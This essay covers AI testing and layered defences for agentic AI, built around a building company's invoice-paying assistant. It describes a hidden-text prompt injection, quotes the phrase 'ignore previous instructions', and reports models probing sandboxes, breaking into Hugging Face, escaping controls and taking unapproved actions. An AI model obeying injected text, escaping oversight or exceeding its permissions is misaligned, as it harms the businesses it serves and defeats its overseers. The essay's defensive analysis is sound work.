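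This exemption removes the government's test from the only kind of model that nobody can fix or withdraw after release. That is a stronger argument against it than the one in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, which cites break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those models were closed, so the break-ins are weak evidence against exempting open ones.

There are reasons not to ban open-weight models or make them hard to release, but none of them is a reason for the government not to test the most capable ones first. Outside researchers can examine open-weight models freely, and defenders can use them without asking a company's permission. Hugging Face's own security team was using open-source models to reconstruct the July attack when OpenAI got in touch. A voluntary American test would also do nothing about models that foreign developers publish.

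### What earlier and repeated testing would fix

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, compares AI testing to chip manufacturing. Measuring a silicon wafer at every step of production shows which step went wrong in time to act on it, while testing only at the end shows just that the wafer failed. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor proposes placing government evaluators alongside the teams that build the models. He says his group at NIST had neither the money nor the access to do this.

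When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often as training went on, and had sometimes received a reward for doing so. A tester who measured this behaviour every week during training could have seen it rising months before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have repaired the faulty tasks that encouraged the probing.

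Repeated testing would help with updates. Suppose that a developer changes a model 50 times a year and that each change has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault during the year is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If a test before each update catches half of the faults, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 39%. That is a big improvement for a fairly mediocre test, though the developer has to run it 50 times. Customers who make large changes of their own would also need to test the version they use.

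More frequent testing would not prevent theft of a model's weights or recover copies that people have already downloaded. It also wouldn't reveal a fault that nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic could have repeated its old audits every day without trying the kind of exercise in which Mythos 5 went wrong.

Testing earlier also adds a risk, because every break-in described here happened during a test with safeguards off. Anthropic says UK AISI also reported an incident while testing Mythos 5, so government testers need secure environments as much as companies do. In Anthropic's first review, 6 of the 141,006 test runs led to a break-in. At that rate, a developer that ran ten times as many tests in equally insecure environments could expect about 60 break-ins.

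## Designing the system on the assumption that the model will fail

Testing a model earlier and more often catches more faults, but some will always remain. Aircraft designers can't rule out faulty parts either, so they plan for failures as well as trying to prevent them. In its guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised designers of large aircraft to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and to make sure that the aircraft can still land safely. The FAA also advised them to assume further failures on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. The guidance that replaced it, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), keeps the rule about single failures.

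In AI, this means treating the model as a part that will sometimes do the wrong thing, and arranging the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes don't become disasters. The designer can start with a list of outcomes to prevent, such as an empty bank account, without knowing how often the model fails or having a complete specification of good behaviour.

### An assistant that reads email and sends money

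Suppose a small building company gives an AI assistant access to its inbox and bank account so that it can read and pay suppliers' invoices. An email arrives that looks like an invoice from the company's timber supplier. It contains a hidden message, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant that the supplier has changed banks and needs $40,000 in a new account immediately, and the assistant sends the money.

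Security researchers call this prompt injection. CAISI's agent hijacking attack on ChatGPT Agent worked the same way. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to expect that some of these attacks will succeed. In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, compared them in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* with an older attack, in which somebody types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers can reliably prevent the older attack because a database can keep commands separate from data. But a language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, and predicts what comes next.

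Developers can make attacks harder by labeling the email as untrusted or training the model to give its instructions priority. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" achieves less, because an attacker can always reword them. None of these methods creates a firm boundary, so David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

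The assistant could also lose money without any attacker. It might pay the same invoice twice, or misread $1,000.00 as $100,000. Restrictions on what it can pay help in these cases too.

### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

The company can start by limiting the assistant's permissions. The assistant has to pay existing suppliers, but it doesn't have to add new ones or change their account numbers. If the bank pays only accounts on a list the assistant can't edit, the fake invoice fails even though the model treated it as real.

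The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. These actions trigger no alarms and the records look normal, because a trusted agent carried them out.

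The NCSC issued further interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. The NCSC told organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It also recommended passwords and keys that expire quickly, since an attacker who hijacks an agent can use every login the agent holds.

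Another protection is to keep untrusted text away from anything with the authority to act. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the building company can't make payments from its account, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

The company can follow this rule by splitting the work. One model reads the email and can only fill in a form with the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compares the form with the company's orders and takes the account number from the company's files. Hidden text in the email can still make the model fill in the form wrongly, but a wrong amount won't match the order, and the form has no space for an account number.

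A person should approve some payments before they are sent, because money is hard to get back. The company might require approval for every payment over $1,000. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. Otherwise an email that hijacks the assistant could also make it skip approval. The person approving the payment also has to see the original order, because the attacker may have dictated the assistant's summary.

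A spending limit works even when a fraudulent payment gets past the other checks. Suppose the bank lets the assistant pay out no more than $5,000 a day without approval, and the bookkeeper checks the account every five working days. The most that the company can lose without somebody approving a bad payment is

daily limit × days until someone notices = $5,000 × 5 = $25,000

Checking daily would reduce this to $5,000. Limiting the size of each payment would do much less by itself, because a hijacked assistant could send a hundred small payments.

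The bookkeeper also needs reliable records. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change almost any file. A dishonest employee asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which destroys the evidence. The building company should therefore keep its logs where the assistant can't alter them, and record failed payments as well as successful ones. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of refused payments may be the first sign of one.

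Finally, the company needs to be able to stop the assistant and undo what it did. The NCSC's August advice was that organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting off its network access. Undoing an action can be harder. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that tampered with a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and then couldn't reverse the change. The building company can make most payments reversible by holding them for 24 hours. The delay does little harm if its suppliers allow 30 days to pay.

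### What several layers are worth

Any of these protections can fail, which is why the company needs more than one. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The basic calculation is simple. If three layers miss shares *m₁*, *m₂* and *m₃* of all attacks, and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

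*m₁* × *m₂* × *m₃*

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss one in a thousand. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if five safety techniques each have a 1% chance of failing, and harm occurs only if all five fail, the chance of harm can be as low as one in ten billion.

The layers have to fail independently for this to work. Suppose instead that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers at once. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. If the layers are independent for those, the share that gets through is

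0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

The total miss rate of about 5% is about fifty times worse than 0.1%, although no single layer has become less accurate. Almost all of the risk now comes from the layers' shared weakness. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the total at about 5%, while adding one without it would cut the total to 0.5%, even if that layer also missed 10% of attacks.

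Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how independent real safety layers are of one another. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that a safety system should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that checked the text of an action for suspicious patterns. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Layers | Missed by each alone | Missed together if independent | Actually missed together |
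|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the AI judge failed almost independently, but the two AI judges together missed nearly five times as many dangerous actions as they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated. A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to the system. When Yang added extra rules for cloud services, the rules alone missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but the extra rules caught nothing new in a system that already had three AI judges and the original rules.

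Nobody was trying to evade Yang's layers, so the good result for fixed rules may not hold against an attacker who knows them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set of cases they hadn't been written for. The building company's list of approved accounts should hold up better, because it permits only a few known accounts, so nobody has to identify every bad one.

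### Why layers fail together

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the parts of a problem that are hard for everyone.

Programs written by AI also share failures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 versions of the program from the original experiment and ran them on a million random inputs. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Combining versions still reduced failures, from an average of about 387 for a single version to about 131 for groups of three that decided by majority vote. If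 the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same developer, shared an underlying architecture, or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This weakens the case for having one strong model check another. Using a second model from a different company should help, but probably less than one would hope.

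Layers can also share an input. If the building company uses one model to screen email, another to read invoices and a third to review payments, all three may read the attacker's words, and one persuasive message could fool them all. The layers may share an administrator too, in which case someone who steals that person's password might be able to edit the list of approved accounts, raise the spending limit and delete the logs.

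Attackers make this worse because they will look for one of the 5% of attacks that defeat every layer and then use it repeatedly. The building company would therefore do better with protections that work in different ways, such as a model that screens email, a list of accounts held by the bank, and a bookkeeper who phones the supplier before changing an account number.

### Vetting the whole system

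Testers who vet only the model might measure how often it obeys hidden instructions. If they vet the system, they can assume that the model has obeyed and find out what happens next. One way is to take the model's place, send the payment program whatever requests they like and try to steal as much as they can. They record the largest loss, how long it took anyone to notice, whether the assistant could be stopped and how much money was recovered.

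Because the testers choose the model's actions in this kind of test, it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise a test or is hiding its abilities. A simple payment program also accepts far fewer kinds of input than a language model, so engineers can check it much more thoroughly. But a very capable model might think of an attack that the testers didn't.

Detection and recovery need testing as well. Testers could put a simulated fraudulent payment into the system, without warning the bookkeeper, and time the response. An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, as OpenAI's June alert before the Hugging Face break-in showed.

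AI developers' safety policies cover recovery in much less detail than prevention. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) argues that they deal mainly with capability tests, release decisions and limits on use, and give little idea of how developers, governments and infrastructure operators would work together after a serious failure. Mengesha blames incentives, because a company that invests in emergency capacity bears the whole cost while the benefits are spread across society.

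The paper proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans saying what they would do if particular events occurred, and what resources they had set aside. A company might forfeit a bond if it didn't act as promised. Comparing the plans could show, for example, that two organisations each expected the other to shut down a dangerous service. A registry can't list every way a general-purpose model might fail, but organisations would also be better prepared for unlisted failures if they had already agreed how to contact each other and who could shut down which systems.

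### Making the argument in a safety case

A company can set out why it thinks its system is safe enough in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI has called a distant goal for AI training. For a small system it can be quite short. The building company's main claim might be that a hijacked assistant can't lose more than $25,000 unless a person approves a bad payment. Three smaller claims support it:

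- The assistant can't make a payment over $1,000 without approval.
- Its other payments can't exceed $5,000 a day.
- The bookkeeper checks the account every five working days and can stop the assistant.

Each claim needs evidence. The company could try some forbidden payments to confirm that the bank refuses them, and look at when the bookkeeper actually checked the account. Writing the argument down also makes it easier to see when it stops being true. For example, if the bookkeeper goes away for ten working days and nobody else checks, the possible loss rises to $50,000.

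British nuclear regulators began using safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety frameworks, and UK AISI made them a research priority in 2024. But Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and keep it up to date until they retire it. AI safety cases tend to focus on release. They also tend to argue that a model is safe because its developer found no serious problems with it, although a regulator would be unlikely to accept an aircraft as safe just because the test planes hadn't crashed.

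A safety case can also become what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that justifies a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's objection that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence, and reply that a proper safety case involves doing this throughout development. Both concerns are good reasons to have somebody outside the project look for flaws in the argument.

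### Auditing the developer

The building company can check its own payment limits, but it can't check whether the model's developer protects the weights from theft or supervises its internal models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the whole developer, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making.

An accurate audit of one product could still mislead people in several ways. A developer's best-known model may be well controlled while a riskier one operates inside the company, as OpenAI's research model did in July. The developer may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. It may also protect its public service well but store the weights carelessly. Safe components can also form an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests in a single chat may still help with a dangerous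 project when software splits the work into many harmless-looking steps.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which describe how confident the auditors can be in their conclusions. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
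| 2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major training runs the company didn't disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

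A company audited at a high level isn't necessarily safe, because auditors at level 3 could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are terrible. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and would typically conclude that they found no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks of testing.

The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, partly because auditors had no reliable way to account for all of a company's computing. Level 2 looks like good value. It would let auditors check what staff do as well as the documented procedures, and $1 million is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

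Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as company governance, once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for changes between reviews.

### Where limits on the system do less

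Limits on a system work best when a harmful action has to go through something that can block it, as a payment has to go through a bank. They are less useful when the harm comes from the information the model gives. If the assistant misreads a contract and tells the building company's owner that a penalty clause doesn't apply, a spending limit won't prevent the loss. The assistant can link to the clause, but that helps only if the owner reads it.

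An attacker could also hide instructions in an email for the assistant to send the company's payroll to a stranger. If the assistant complies, nobody can undo the leak once the stranger has read it. The company can restrict the addresses its assistant writes to, but the developer of a public chatbot can't, because the chatbot has to answer strangers. When somebody asks the chatbot for instructions for a weapon, the last safeguard the developer controls is the filter on the answer.

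A criminal can strip the developer's protections from an open-weight model, but the potential victim's protections still work. The building company's bank will refuse to pay an unapproved account whichever model wrote the fake invoice. Defences like this become more important as more capable models become available to download.

The hardest case is a very capable model that works against its limits. It might find a flaw in the payment program, talk the bookkeeper into approving a transfer, or steal small amounts for months. The NCSC warned in August that agents might discover weaknesses in their own controls and escape from a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents already had. Such a model could also look for one attack that defeats every layer, so multiplying the layers' failure rates would be especially misleading. Researchers are studying how to contain models that resist control, but it is unclear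 how well any limits would hold against a model much more capable than the people supervising it.

A limit enforced by the bank's computers should be harder to defeat than one in the company's software, because the assistant would have to break into those computers as well.

### The cost in usefulness and attention

Every layer sometimes blocks something harmless. If three layers each stop 2% of legitimate payments, and their mistakes are independent, the share of legitimate payments that at least one of them stops is

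1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

The independence that makes the layers good at catching attacks also increases the share of legitimate payments they block. If all three layers stopped the same ones, that share would be only 2%.

Human approval can be even more burdensome. Suppose the assistant makes 60 payments a day and a person needs four minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take four hours, which might be longer than it would take to pay the invoices by hand. If only six payments a day exceed $1,000, checking just those takes 24 minutes, and the daily limit caps the losses from the rest.

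Asking for fewer approvals may also make each one more reliable, because somebody who approves 60 routine payments a day will probably start clicking without reading. Agents can also act faster than people can review their work, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* mentions in its account of the agencies' guidance. Fast-moving work has to rely mainly on automatic limits, and people can concentrate on the few decisions that would be hard to reverse.

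The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents little independence at first and expanding it as operators learn how the system behaves. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Taken literally, that would rule out an assistant with access to a bank account. This seems too strict for a company whose bank limits the assistant's spending to an amount the company can afford to lose, but sensible for one that can't get such a limit.

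The agencies also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work. If most of the building company's suppliers can send invoices in a standard electronic format, an ordinary program could pay them without a language model reading a stranger's email.
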